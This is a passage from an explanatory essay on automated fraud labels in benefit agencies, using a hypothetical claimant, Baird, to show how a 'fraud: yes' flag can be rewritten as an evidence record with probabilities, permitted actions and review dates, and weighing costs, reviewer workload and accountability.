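In the first example, a good label must be worth 1 ÷ (TPR − FPR) to members of group B. TPR − FPR is how much complying improves a person's chance of getting that label. If this difference were 85 percentage points, as for the model at Baird's agency, the label would have to be worth about 1.18 times the gap between the groups' average costs. Penn and Patty prove that unequal consequences are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout. Equal consequences are enough to achieve equality in the second example, but in the third they do so only by making both groups behave worse.

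Penn and Patty point out that means-tested benefits and income-based fines already attach different amounts to the same decision. They don't recommend their mechanism for any particular use. An agency that suspended payments for one nationality but only wrote letters to another would be very hard to defend. The argument also applies only to behaviour people can still change, so it doesn't cover a form Baird has already submitted.

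Reducing severity equally for everyone avoids the unequal treatment but can weaken deterrence. In the model, halving the value of a good label also halves the burden people will accept to comply.

### Rewriting "fraud: yes"

Suppose Baird's agency has simplified its label even further, to "fraud: yes", and still holds every payment it applies to. It could replace the label with this record:

| Field | Entry |
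|---|---|
| Observation | Two other claimants share this address; bank account opened three weeks before the claim |
| Probability | 12 in 100 past claims with this score were fraudulent |
| Missing evidence | Tenancy agreement; whether the house contains separate flats |
| Source | Model and agency records; no person has reviewed the claim |
| Permitted actions | Ask for documents; telephone the landlord if the claimant agrees |
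| Not permitted | Hold payment, refuse the claim or share this record on this evidence alone |
| Review date | 14 days from now; the record lapses unless a named caseworker renews it with a reason |

Another claimant, Graham Pike, applies in the same week and also gets a score of 0.12. He says he rents a room at a shared address, but he lives elsewhere with a partner whose income he has hidden.

When the label is "fraud: yes", the agency stops payments to both Pike and Baird. Pike has a forged tenancy agreement ready, so his money arrives within days. Baird's landlord is slow to answer, so Baird waits a month, and the council refuses to give him more time to pay his tax. The main advantage of the hold is that a less prepared fraudster might have given up when the payment stopped.

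Under the new record, both men receive their first payment. The caseworker sees that she needs to know about the housing, and both men agree to the call because refusing would look bad. Baird's landlord explains about the flats, and she closes the record that afternoon. Pike's supposed landlord has never heard of him. If landlords deny the tenancy in 80% of fraudulent claims like these and 2% of honest ones, the chance that Pike's claim is fraudulent is now

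(0.12 × 0.80) ÷ (0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

That is above the 60% needed for a suspension but below the 95% needed for a penalty. The caseworker can now hold his next payment, but she must hear his explanation before anyone considers punishing him.

Of 100 claimants with this score, 88 are honest and 12 are fraudsters. The old label suspends all of them. The new procedure suspends about two of the honest claimants and 10 of the fraudsters. If both versions eventually catch the same frauds, and each fraudster receives one extra payment of £400 under the new one, it costs £4,800 more. The extra cost is justified if sparing an honest household a month without money is worth more than about £56.

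Most of this gain comes from ending the automatic hold. If the hold stayed in place, even a record this careful would leave Baird without money while the caseworker read it. The fields help the caseworker choose the right check, and they keep an unresolved question from reaching the council as a finding. The phone call also has a drawback, since it reveals to the landlord that the agency is checking his tenant.

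### Delay, extra work and hidden responsibility

Some decisions can't wait for a phone call. A bank may have milliseconds to decline a card payment, and money sent to a thief may never come back. But the bank can act immediately without recording that the customer is a fraudster. For example, it could delay a transfer for 24 hours, then release it unless someone finds a reason to extend the delay.

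A mildly worded label is more dangerous where delay could lead to a death. A child-protection worker might leave a case marked "further information needed" until Monday. The record should therefore state how soon someone must act and what happens if nobody does. An observation such as "three unexplained injuries in two weeks" can also convey more urgency than "high risk".

An agency can estimate the extra work. If each of its 5,850 yearly flags took another 15 minutes, that would add about 1,460 hours a year, or roughly one full-time post on top of the 25 agents it already needs. Higher accuracy targets can require much more review. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, 0.8% of Claude Opus 5's cases needed review for a target of 71% correct, 22.4% for 76% and 37.9% for 80%. If an agency demands careful review without funding the staff time, reviewers will probably approve flags reflexively.

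Softer labels can also hide who is responsible. If Baird's letter mentions only "additional checks", he may not realize that the agency suspects him, so he can't answer the suspicion. Officials can use a neutral recommendation to avoid responsibility as easily as they can use an accusation, and public scrutiny may not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

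The record should therefore name the official who approved the threshold and the caseworker who can renew or withdraw the label. An agency can also test reviewers by occasionally planting a harmless but wrong recommendation. Hsu and colleagues suggest this for AI agents, but warn that staff need protection from being punished over the results. Once the agency suspects someone such as Pike of fraud, it should use the word "fraud", because he needs to know what he is accused of before he can defend himself.
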